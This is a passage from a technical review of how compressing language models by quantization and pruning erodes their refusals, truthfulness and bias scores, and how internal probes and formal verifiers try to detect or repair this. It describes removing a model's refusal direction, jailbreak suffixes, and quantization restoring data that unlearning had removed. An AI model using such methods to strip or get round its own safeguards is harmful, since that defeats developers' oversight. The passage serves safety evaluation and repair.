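| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 72.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 43.9% | 45.3% |
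| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 55.8% | 56.0% |

The GPTQ version of Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.1 points in English but 9.1 points in Arabic, so a developer who tested it only in English would miss the larger loss. Scores under FP8 and LLM.int8(), two 8-bit methods that choose their scales while the model runs, stayed within four points of the original in every language.

The judge could also label a reply invalid if it was irrelevant or nonsensical, so a drop in safe replies does not necessarily mean an equal rise in harmful ones. Some of the lost Korean and Arabic refusals may have become nonsense. For Llama-3.1-8B, the larger problem existed before compression, when the model gave safe replies to fewer than one in six Korean requests.

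### Truthfulness, deception and bias

Refusal and willingness to deceive can change separately. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B with 300 prompts per benchmark. They used DeceptionBench to measure how often a model goes along with a request to deceive, and SORRY-Bench to measure how often it carries out an unsafe request.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Complies with deceptive requests | Fulfills unsafe requests | Follows ordinary instructions |
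| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 42.7% | 14.7% | 83.3% |
| 8 bits | 47.0% | 13.3% | 80.3% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 45.3% | 11.0% | 77.7% |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 53.7% | 19.0% | 82.3% |

With plain 4-bit rounding, compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points, although the model followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before. The AWQ version complied slightly more often with deceptive requests and slightly less often with unsafe ones. Only the 11-point rise is clearly larger than chance would produce. If one treats the two runs as separate samples of 300, chance alone could move the rate of unsafe answers by about six points.

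DeceptionBench used in this way is close to a refusal test, because the user asks for the deception. The MASK benchmark was built to detect whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. None of the quantization studies discussed here ran such a test, so they provide little evidence about how quantization affects honesty in that narrower sense.

There is more evidence on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, every quantized version of Qwen3-4B scored within 1.2 points of the original's 51.5%. Kharinaev and colleagues tested factual accuracy with questions that require facts from several documents. Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.4% correctly at 16 bits, 65.5% to 67.2% at 4 bits and 61.7% to 65.3% at 2 bits, depending on the quantization method. Most 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B lost similarly little, but the version quantized with QUIK dropped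 from 71.8% to 51.9%. These errors could reflect lost knowledge or weaker reasoning rather than dishonesty.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, used a broader measure of truthfulness that includes hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken claims. They expressed each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. Six quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B kept between 91% and 95% of their truthfulness, a modest but consistent loss.

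Even so, a stable truthfulness score can be meaningless. Agnihotri and colleagues also rounded a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 4 bits, which cut its score on programming problems from 41.5% to 9.2%, but its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.9% to 48.8%. The test only compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so the model never had to write its own. Truthfulness is hard to judge when models do write their own answers. Kadadekar's two judge models agreed on 91.1% of the refusal labels but only 73.8% of the TruthfulQA labels.

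The findings on bias conflict. Al Hakim and colleagues asked models questions about social groups in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. Apart from one combination that produced only garbled text, quantization moved the bias scores by at most 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. Five of the six quantized versions that von Rad and colleagues tested lost between 23% and 33% of their fairness score, while the AWQ version of Qwen-2.5-7B gained 3%. Their score averages the ratios between compressed and original results on tests of stereotypes, derogatory remarks and preferences. If the original does badly on one test, even a small change produces a large ratio, which could exaggerate the loss. The tests grouped under "bias" also differ so much that a result on one shouldn't be assumed to hold for the others.

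Quantization can also restore information, such as private data, that a developer tried to remove from a model through further training, called unlearning. Wee and colleagues cite experiments published by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, in which quantization restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that unlearning had apparently removed. Rounding is a plausible explanation. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31, and a 4-bit grid has steps of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change to that weight. The 83% is a maximum, so unlearning may often survive quantization better than this, but testing the 16-bit model can't establish that the information is gone from a 4-bit copy.

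### Pruning half the weights

von Rad and colleagues also removed half of the weights from the same two models with two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. The table shows what share of the original scores each pruned model kept.

| Model | Method | Reasoning kept | Safety kept | Truthfulness kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda | 40.2% | 100.7% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT | 47.5% | 100.9% | 92.1% |
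| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda | 79.2% | 76.7% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SparseGPT | 76.5% | 78.3% | 96.6% |

Llama lost more than half of its reasoning ability but none of its measured safety, while Qwen kept far more of its reasoning but lost over a fifth of its safety score. These results fit the earlier finding of Hasan and colleagues that moderate pruning made some chat models harder to jailbreak, but they also show that the effect can't be relied on in other models. Llama may also have scored well partly because it fails to write usable harmful answers, like the pruned image-and-text model described earlier.

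### Why quality scores miss lost refusals

Von Rad and colleagues tested 17 compressed versions and found that those with higher general performance tended to be more truthful (rank correlation 0.73). Safety had almost no correlation with general performance (−0.04). A developer can therefore learn something about a compressed model's truthfulness from its benchmark scores, but almost nothing about its safety. Seventeen versions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between general performance and safety, but even that would be a weak reason to skip a safety test.

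Kadadekar correlated every quality measure with every safety measure, separately for each model. In all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. BERTScore rose with refusal in three models and fell with it in the other three. Each correlation rests on only a handful of versions, and one would also expect such splits if quality and refusal were unrelated, but in either case quality can't stand in for refusal. Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on how a model words the openings of its refusals. It flagged all ten versions in the table above, but Kadadekar set its thresholds on the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on new ones.

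Some safety benchmarks are no better, evidently because answering questions about safety and refusing dangerous requests are different abilities. SafetyBench, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. As a check on their tests, Kharinaev and colleagues included an "abliterated" Llama model, whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored lowest on their open-ended questions, but its SafetyBench score did not distinguish it from the original. Conversely, in tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench accuracy from 76.5% to 34.7%, while the share of harmful replies to English requests rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

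### How far these measurements reach

Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion weights, and none is among the largest commercial systems. Larger models seem to keep their refusals better, up to a point. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, kept its refusals at 4 bits, while the 7-billion version lost some. At 2 bits, even the largest model tested lost nearly all of its refusals.

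Judges probably introduce larger errors. Kadadekar measured refusal both by matching typical phrases and with a judge model, and the two rates differed by 65 percentage points for one version of Mistral-7B. Gibberish is a particular problem because classifiers can count it as a successful attack. When Al Hakim and colleagues applied the quantization method SmoothQuant to Gemma-7B, the model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, but their automatic classifiers gave it an attack success rate of 100% on two benchmarks. The researchers noticed the error and left this version out of their later analysis.

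A similar error probably inflates one of the largest effects in *Jagged Robustness*. With 4-bit rounding, the rate at which Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But Agnihotri and colleagues also classed 42% of its replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive. The two shares add up to 119.6%, so at least 19.6% of all replies must have been counted as both fulfilling the request and incoherent, which is nearly as much as the whole increase. The figures therefore don't show that the model had become much more dangerous, though it had clearly broken down.

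Most of the tests also use single prompts, and longer conversations can change the ranking of models. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals in staged conversations that built up trust or used role-play. Mistral-7B lost none in those conversations, but it lost 15.2% on single AdvBench requests. Single-prompt results therefore may not predict how much refusal a model will lose in longer conversations.

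### What repairs have achieved

*Q-resafe* is a method for retraining a quantized model to refuse as the original did. It sends each training prompt to both models, treats the original's reply as the better one, and trains the quantized model to prefer such replies, changing only the weights that seem most important for safety. In the 4-bit QLoRA version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues got the attack success rate down to 2.4%. Ordinary preference training on all the weights reached the same rate but took 3.8 hours of processor time instead of 1.2. The safety gain therefore came from the new training data, while selecting weights shortened the training.

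Chen and colleagues also tried a repair without training that keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4 bits. At a temperature of 0.95, the attack success rate was 29.8% for the original Llama-2 model, 37.1% for the 4-bit AWQ model and 30.6% for the repaired model. Across six sampling methods, the repaired model stayed within 1.3 points of the original. Because these comparisons use the same sampling settings for each model, they are fairer than comparing the AWQ model's 42.4% under one of the six methods with the original's 0.3% under default settings.

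These results show that a repair can restore the average rate of harmful answers in two models of about 7 billion weights, but not that the repaired models refuse the same prompts as the originals. Because the method always treats the original's reply as the better one, it can also teach the quantized model the original's mistakes. Chen and colleagues used two general benchmarks to check that the models remained useful, but these aren't designed to detect refusals of harmless requests.

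Al Hakim and colleagues likewise keep some weights at 16 bits, choosing those whose changes most affect safety and fairness relative to general ability. In their main experiments they keep 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. That saves 30% of the memory, compared with 75% for a fully 4-bit model. The model may be safer than its 4-bit counterpart mostly because it is much less compressed.

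The method also did far more than preserve the original model's safety behavior. In Korean, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies rose from 15.2% before quantization to 66.1% after, and in Arabic it rose from 31.9% to 89.1%. The method involves no training, so rounding the remaining 40% of the weights must have changed the model's behavior a great deal, unless the scoring is wrong. The quantized model is substantially different from the one the developer tested, although users may welcome the extra refusals. Testers would still need to check whether it also refuses harmless requests in those languages.

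The right repair for damage from KV cache quantization depends on the model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes a procedure that locates the damage in a model using a small set of prompts and about 35 minutes on a GPU. In Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. Giving each group of 64 cache channels its own quantization scale hardly helped Qwen, but it cut Gemma-2-9B's loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%.

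The chosen repair undid between 52% and 97.8% of the damage in the eight models with substantial losses. Mistral-7B still lost 7.3% of its refusals after the repair, so an operator who applied the procedure without testing the result could still be running a model with a sizable loss. Phi-3.5-mini needed 47% more cache memory with the repair than with uniform quantization.

Efforts to prevent safety loss during quantization have so far brought smaller gains. Wee and colleagues tested a safety-aware objective with 4-bit weights and activations. On SafetyBench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 before quantization, 58.0 with the best ordinary objective and 60.1 with theirs. In three other models, their objective beat the best ordinary one by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Llama's 60.1 was the best result from five strengths of the safety term, all measured on SafetyBench itself, and the other four scored between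 58.1 and 59.0. Because SafetyBench scores did not distinguish a Llama model without refusals from the original, a two-point gain is weak evidence that the quantized model refuses more dangerous requests.

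## Checking whether the internal basis of refusal survived

Behavioral tests of refusal rely on judges, which sometimes count gibberish as a harmful answer. Measuring the activations inside a compressed model requires no judge, and often the model doesn't have to generate a reply. If refusal depends on a recognizable pattern in the network, a tester could check whether that pattern is still there after compression.

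### Finding and comparing refusal directions

For each token, a layer's activations are a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in this space. The farther a prompt's activations lie along it, the more readily the model refuses. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for this direction in compressed versions of two Llama chat models.

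They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is the difference between two averages:

r = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

Each layer and position gives a different candidate direction, so they tested the candidates on further prompts. If a direction r controls refusal, adding it to the activations should make the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it should make the model answer harmful ones. Erasing it means replacing every activation x with x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In every compressed version, they found a single direction that passed both tests.

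They then compared each direction with the original model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Four quantized versions, made with LLM.int8() or 4-bit AWQ, scored between 0.990 and 0.996. Pruning half the weights changed the direction much more. The table also shows how many of 100 harmful requests each pruned version failed to refuse, first without and then with a suffix designed to break its safety training.

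| Version | Cosine similarity | Not refused, plain | Not refused, with suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary text | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Smallest weights removed | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary text | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |

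Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning is less safe than quantization because it moves the refusal direction. Their figures fit this poorly, since in both models the Wanda version whose direction had moved further resisted the suffixes better. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. In all four versions that scored below 0.9, the selection procedure had picked a different token position than in the original model, and directions taken from two positions might differ just as much within the original model.

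There is better evidence that the direction still matters in pruned models. When Chhabra and Khalili slightly amplified the part of one layer's output that lies along the original direction, one pruned version's failures to refuse plain requests fell by 41%, though that is only about seven prompts out of 100.

### Why refusal can collapse while its direction survives

Kadadekar compared the refusal directions of six uncompressed models with those of their eleven 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. Similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every quantized version, including one whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points. Similarity also didn't separate the dangerous versions from the others (p = 0.606). Eleven versions are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a tester who accepted anything above 0.97 would have approved them all.

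Cosine similarity leaves out much of what determines behavior. Suppose the reference model refuses when a prompt's activations reach 6 along the refusal direction, and that harmful prompts average 10 and harmless ones 2. If quantization lowers both averages by 5, the typical harmful prompt reaches only 5, so the model answers it. The difference between the averages is still 8, in the same direction, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1. Averaging also hides errors that vary from prompt to prompt. These largely cancel out over 128 prompts, but each one still affects the reply to its own prompt. Damage to later layers can also stop the model from acting on a refusal signal that is still present.

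An experiment unrelated to compression supports the idea that position along the refusal direction matters. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), pushing a model's activations along a refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases, while an equally large push in a random direction restored it in one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, built a score that comes closer to measuring this position. They compute the refusal direction once, in a reference model, and then measure how closely a variant's activations on harmful prompts and jailbreaks align with it. The calculation uses only 33 prompts. They convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100 using other variants with known attack success rates. On 18 variants not used in this calibration, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that got no harmful answer. It ranked 83% of all pairs correctly.

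The raw alignment also produced clear errors. Lexi-Uncensored-V2, a Llama variant, had positive alignment on harmful requests but complied with 93.9% of them. A Gemma variant had lower alignment than its reference but gave harmful answers less often (7.6% compared with 23.0%). Huang and colleagues developed the score for fine-tuned and merged models, some of which have lost nearly all their refusals. Their results don't show that it would detect a ten-point drop in refusal rate caused by quantization.

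Kadadekar also examined individual neurons. In each layer studied, he or she classed the 5% whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts as safety-associated. Quantization error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the rest, a difference too consistent to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in versions that kept their refusals as in those that lost them (p = 0.979). The larger error may partly explain why quantization can harm refusal at all, but the ratio doesn't help identify the models where it does.

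### Predicting which repair will work

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* presents a more successful internal measure, though for rounding the KV cache rather than the weights. Each position in a key or value list is called a channel, and a few outlier channels vary over a much wider range than the rest. If the whole layer shares one rounding grid, these outliers make it coarser, as they do with weights. How much this damages refusal depends on whether refusal relies on the channels with narrow ranges or the ones with wide ranges.

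To find out, a tester first rounds the cache of one layer at a time and picks the layer that causes the most flips. The tester then rounds that layer in two ways and computes the Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − (share of refusals lost with a separate grid for each channel) / (share lost with one grid for the layer)

In Mistral-7B, layer 3 lost 34.2% of refusals with one grid and 7.9% with separate grids, so PCR is 1 − 7.9/34.2, or 76.9%.

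The paper's Proposition 1 is about what a high or low value should mean in terms of rounding error rather than lost refusals. A b-bit grid spanning a range R has 2^b − 1 steps, each of size Δ = R / (2^b − 1). If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, their mean square is Δ²/12.

Take two channels and 4 bits, which gives 15 steps. Channel A has a range of 15, channel B has a range of 3, and refusal depends only on B. With a shared grid, the step is 15/15 = 1 and the mean squared error in B is 1/12, or 0.083. With its own grid, B has a step of 3/15 = 0.2 and an error of 0.04/12, or 0.0033. Separate grids therefore remove 1 − 0.0033/0.083 = 96% of the error that matters for refusal. The 12 and the number of steps cancel, which leaves 1 − (3/15)². For any set of refusal-relevant channels with ranges R_c, the same calculation gives:

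PCR for error = 1 − (average of R_c² over those channels) / R²

| Refusal depends on | Average of R_c² | PCR for error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel B only | 9 | 96% |
| Both channels | 117 | 48% |
| Channel A only | 225 | 0% |

A high PCR suggests that finer grids will repair the damage. A low PCR suggests that refusal depends on channels that already had as many steps as the grid allowed, so keeping the affected layers at 16 bits is the better repair.

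Experiments on individual channels are consistent with this account. In DeepSeek-7B, putting all channels of the critical layer on one 3-bit grid eliminated 33.3% of refusals. Rounding only the outliers eliminated none, and rounding only the other channels eliminated 2.1%, so the damage evidently came from making the outliers and the other channels share a grid. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding only the outliers eliminated 31.2% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% of channels eliminated 6.2%, so refusal in that model depends partly on the outliers.

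The link between quantization error and refusals is less certain. The number of bits cancels out of the formula but matters a great deal in practice. KIVI, which gives each key channel its own quantization grid, reversed 84.7% of Qwen-2.5-7B's losses at 4 bits but only 22.5% at 2 bits.

The paper also offers a model of why refusals disappear so abruptly. If a prompt lies a distance m above the refusal threshold and rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of losing the refusal is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −m/σ. That chance is 2.3% when m is twice σ, and it rises to 15.9% if σ doubles. But noise that is equally likely to push either way can never flip more than half of the refusals, and Gemma-2-9B lost nearly all of them at 2 bits, so in the worst cases rounding must push activations systematically toward compliance or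 break the network in some other way.

### How well PCR has worked

The paper reports that PCR indicated the right kind of repair in all nine main models and in OLMo-2-7B, whose model family was not used to develop the method. OLMo-2's PCR was 100%, with the damage concentrated in one layer, so the rule called for a separate grid for each group of 64 channels. On 200 new harmful prompts, this repair cut the share of lost refusals from 58.0% to zero.

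Rotation is a more demanding test because it helped some models and harmed another. It mixes the channels before rounding so that no single channel is an outlier. At 2 bits, it cut Gemma-2-9B's losses from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen-2.5-7B's from 80.2% to 92.4%. Of the four models tested, Gemma had the highest PCR and Qwen had the lowest, at 54.5%.

Nine correct predictions out of nine are limited evidence for the rule, because a prediction counts as correct if the recommended repair reduces the losses, and finer grids nearly always do. KIVI did not increase the losses in any of 16 tests. PCR also predicted the size of the benefit poorly. DeepSeek-7B, with a PCR of 87.5%, recovered 22.1% of its lost refusals under 2-bit KIVI, about the same as Qwen. No model scored below 30%, where the rule recommends 16-bit layers alone, so that part of the rule is untested.

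The paper's recommendations don't always follow its four-step rule. Under the rule, a model with a high PCR and damage spread over many layers should get finer grids combined with some 16-bit layers. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B fit that description, but the recommended repair for both was finer grids alone.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The protocol normally computes PCR from 20 prompts. When the researchers drew 1,000 such samples for Mistral-7B, the middle 90% of the results ranged from 0% to 100%. For Gemma-2-9B with a shared grid, 95.8% of the samples contained no flips, which leaves PCR undefined. Because PCR is a ratio of flips, the tester has to generate and judge replies to compute it. PCR helps locate damage that a behavioral test has found, but it doesn't replace the test.

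### Changes in how a model words its refusals

Kadadekar calls the screen that caught all ten dangerous versions the Refusal Template Stability Index, or RTSI. It doesn't look inside the network at all. It relies on the observation that a healthy chat model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases. The index tracks four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, the entropy (a measure of variety) of the openings, and the average length of a refusal. For each feature i, the tester takes the size of the change from the reference model and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across all versions studied:

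RTSI = sum over i of w_i × (rescaled change in feature i)

Each weight w_i is proportional to its feature's correlation with lost refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points, the share of distinct openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. This model's score was 0.43, and Kadadekar classes scores of 0.40 or higher as high risk.

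With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 compressed versions, including those ten. Kadadekar also recomputed the weights 45 times, each time leaving out one version and then scoring it. The index still flagged all ten, but this check was only partly independent because the features and the cutoff stayed the same. The share of distinct openings alone flagged nine of the ten.

It is unclear what the index adds to counting refusals. To compute it, a tester has to collect replies to harmful prompts and pick out the refusals, which is most of the work of measuring the refusal rate. Kadadekar reports that the change in the raw refusal rate caught only eight of the ten at a similar cutoff. This is odd, because a version counted as dangerous only if its refusal rate fell by at least ten points. The index would be more useful if wording changed before refusals were lost, but these results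 don't show whether it does.

### Reading danger recognition before the reply

The protocol in *Silent Alarm* measures whether a model distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones before it writes anything. The protocol uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. The lens estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the final layer, averaged over 100 ordinary texts. This estimate can be used to translate a layer's activations into a ranked list of tokens the model is disposed to use later. The researchers call the space of such activations J-space.

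They read the list at the last token of the prompt. In each layer, they take the top 100 tokens and count how many appear in a fixed lexicon of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality. They add up the counts over all layers and compare 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. The score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one. If dangerous prompts had counts of 9, 7 and 4 and harmless ones had 5 and 2, the dangerous prompt would have the higher count in five of the six pairs, for a score of 0.83. A score of 0.5 means no recognition of danger.

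| Model | SafetyAUC at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 bits | Harmful answers, 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.000 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | −0.006 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | −0.004 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | −0.041 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.003 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | +0.086 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

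The score clearly identifies the model with a deliberately removed refusal direction, but it is much less informative about quantization. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most recognition at 4 bits but gave slightly fewer harmful answers. A combined score, which also counts words that signal willingness to comply, fell in all three ordinary Qwen3 models, although none of them gave more harmful answers. The decline could be an early sign of weakness against other attacks, or a false alarm. No version's rate of harmful answers changed by more than three points, so the study can't show whether the protocol would detect a real collapse.

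High recognition doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. The model with extra safety training scored 0.976 on recognition but had a harmful-answer rate of 34.5%. Some of those answers were probably misgraded, because this model tends to warn the user and then suggest a lawful alternative, which the grader may misclassify as harmful.

### Explaining, screening and certifying

Internal measures have been most useful for explaining failures, at least in the KV cache. Researchers there changed specific channels and layers and observed the effect on refusals, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Refusals lost after weight quantization have not yet been explained this well. Kadadekar's four internal probes also covered the uncertainty of the first token and the calibration of the model's confidence, but none could distinguish the dangerous versions from the rest.

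Using these measures to decide which versions to test first makes sense mainly when there are many versions to check. For one Llama variant, Huang and colleagues needed 545 seconds to set up and compute their score and 572 seconds to run the behavioral test. For five variants, they needed 907 and 2,862 seconds. These times exclude the behavioral tests needed for calibration. Direct testing takes little time in any case. Kadadekar's safety tests took about 35 hours of GPU time for 51 versions, or roughly 40 minutes each, plus less than 20 minutes each for the main judge.

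A bad score is therefore a good reason to test a version sooner, but the evidence is too weak to justify skipping the test when the score is good. Even if Kadadekar's ten dangerous versions had been a fresh random sample, catching all ten would be compatible with a true detection rate of 72%.

None of the measures can certify that refusal has survived. Certification would require a rule that converts an internal measurement into a limit on lost refusals and that holds for models and prompts outside the study that produced it. Kadadekar's results refute any useful rule of this kind for cosine similarity. Huang and colleagues' score is relative to a reference model, and every reference model gets the same value however many harmful requests it answers. Kadadekar and *Silent Alarm* both state that passing their screens does not certify safety. A guarantee would require tracing the rounding error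 through every layer and bounding its effect on the output.

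## Proving that two small networks give close outputs

For small networks, programs called verifiers can bound how much compression changes the output. A verifier takes the reference network, the compressed network, a tolerance ε and a region of inputs, usually a box that sets a lowest and highest value for each input variable. It tries to prove that the two outputs differ by less than ε everywhere in the region. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input for which the outputs differ by ε or more), or no answer in the time allowed. Testing can't replace the proof, because a box contains far too many inputs to try.

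### Why subtracting two ranges fails

The obvious method, subtracting one network's output range from the other's, can greatly overestimate the difference between their outputs because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. For example, consider two networks that each have one input x between 0 and 1 and two layers of one weight each. The reference network has weights 1.00 and 3.00, so its output is 3x and lies between 0 and 3. The compressed network has weights 0.98 and 2.95, so its output is 2.891x and lies between 0 and 2.891. Subtracting the ranges pairs the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, which gives a difference between −2.891 and 3. For the same x, the true difference is 0.109x, which never exceeds 0.109.

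The method fails even when it compares a network with itself. Subtracting the range 0 to 3 from an identical range gives −3 to 3, although the actual difference is always zero.

Some verifiers reduce the problem by keeping formulas instead of ranges, so that 3x − 2.891x becomes 0.109x. This works only while the formulas stay linear. The networks in this field mostly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If a neuron's value is negative for some inputs in the box and positive for others, no single linear formula describes its output. A verifier may then use a range and lose the connection to x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(2.1x) lies between 0 and 2.1, and ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting the ranges gives −2 to 2.1, while the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

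In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested two existing verifiers on this task by joining two copies of one network into a larger network that outputs the difference between their outputs. DeepPoly could not prove that the difference was close to zero, no matter how long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. The paper's own tool, also called ReluDiff, took less than a second.

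Verifiers for single networks are also awkward to use here because their standard input language, VNN-LIB, can't describe a property of two networks. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) offers a language that can. One example states that the first outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 whenever all five inputs are between 0 and 1. The platform translates such statements into a form that existing verifiers accept, though the property may be no easier to prove.

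### Carrying the difference forward

ReluDiff pairs each neuron of one network with its counterpart in the other and bounds the difference between them, layer by layer. Let x1 and x2 be the values that enter a layer in the reference and compressed networks, δ = x1 − x2 their difference, and W1 and W2 the layer's weights. Adding and subtracting W1·x2 gives the difference after the layer:

δ_new = W1·x1 − W2·x2 = W1·δ + (W1 − W2)·x2

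The first term is the difference already present in the layer's inputs, scaled by the layer's weights. The second is the difference that compressing this layer adds. If the layer also adds constants, called biases, the difference between the two networks' biases is added too.

In the example, δ starts at zero because both networks receive the same x. After the first layer, δ is (1.00 − 0.98)·x, which is at most 0.02, and x2 is at most 0.98. After the second layer, δ is at most 3.00 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.06 + 0.049 = 0.109, which is the true maximum. For two identical networks, W1 − W2 is zero in every layer, so δ stays at zero no matter how deep they are.

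The bound is rarely this exact in larger networks. Each neuron sums many such terms, and rounding errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. A verifier can use this cancellation only if it tracks how each error depends on the input. Otherwise it has to use the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign.

### ReLUs and smaller boxes

Within a given box, a neuron can be always on (never negative before the ReLU), always off, or on for some inputs and off for others, so a pair of neurons has nine possible combinations. The ReLU leaves δ unchanged if both are always on and makes it zero if both are always off. If one is always on and the other always off, δ becomes plus or minus the value of the active neuron.

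For most of the remaining combinations, the verifier has to overestimate, but it can base the estimate on δ instead of on two separate ranges. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. For 2.1x and 2x, the difference before the ReLU is between −0.1 and 0.1, so it stays in that range afterwards. Using the separate ranges would give a much looser estimate of −2 to 2.1.

If the final bound is still too loose, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds each half separately. Cutting this example at x = 0 gives the exact answer. Both neurons are off in the left half, so the difference is zero, and both are on in the right half, so the difference is 0.1x.

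When a network has several inputs, the verifier has to choose which input's range to cut. ReluDiff estimates how strongly each input affects the difference between the outputs, multiplies this estimate by the width of the input's range, and cuts the range with the largest product. For one property checked on 42 aircraft collision avoidance networks, Paulsen and colleagues report that ReluDiff used about 66,000 boxes and finished in under a minute, while ReluVal used more than 66 million boxes and took more than six hours.

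Cutting boxes into smaller ones suits networks with few inputs. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 784 pixels in a small image gives 2^784. Paulsen and colleagues designed their method for control systems with few inputs and leave open whether cutting works as well for other networks.

### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had cut from 32 to 16 bits. Forty-five belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each of these takes five measurements of distance, angle and speed and has 300 neurons. The others recognize handwritten digits or human movements and have 300 to 4,096 neurons. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413. Most of its failures involved the largest digit network. When every pixel could change by up to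 3 of 255 gray levels, it proved only 22 of 100 properties.

For each property, ReluDiff bounds only the score of one target label. Another label's score could rise enough to overtake it, so ReluDiff's proofs don't show that the networks classify every input in the box the same way. The tolerances are also fairly wide. For ACAS Xu, ε is 0.05 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened the bounds in two ways. When the difference after a ReLU has to be estimated, ReluDiff often bounds it with two fixed numbers, while NeuroDiff uses linear expressions in δ. For example, if δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the fixed upper bound is 0.1, but 0.5δ + 0.05 is also a valid upper bound and falls to zero at δ = −0.1. NeuroDiff also gives some hidden differences their own symbols, so the verifier can cancel part of an unknown error that reaches a later neuron by two routes.

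Paulsen and Wang illustrate the gains with a network that has two inputs between −2 and 2 and two layers of two neurons each. The compressed version has its weights rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
| --- | --- |
| Two separate analyses, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, linear expressions only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
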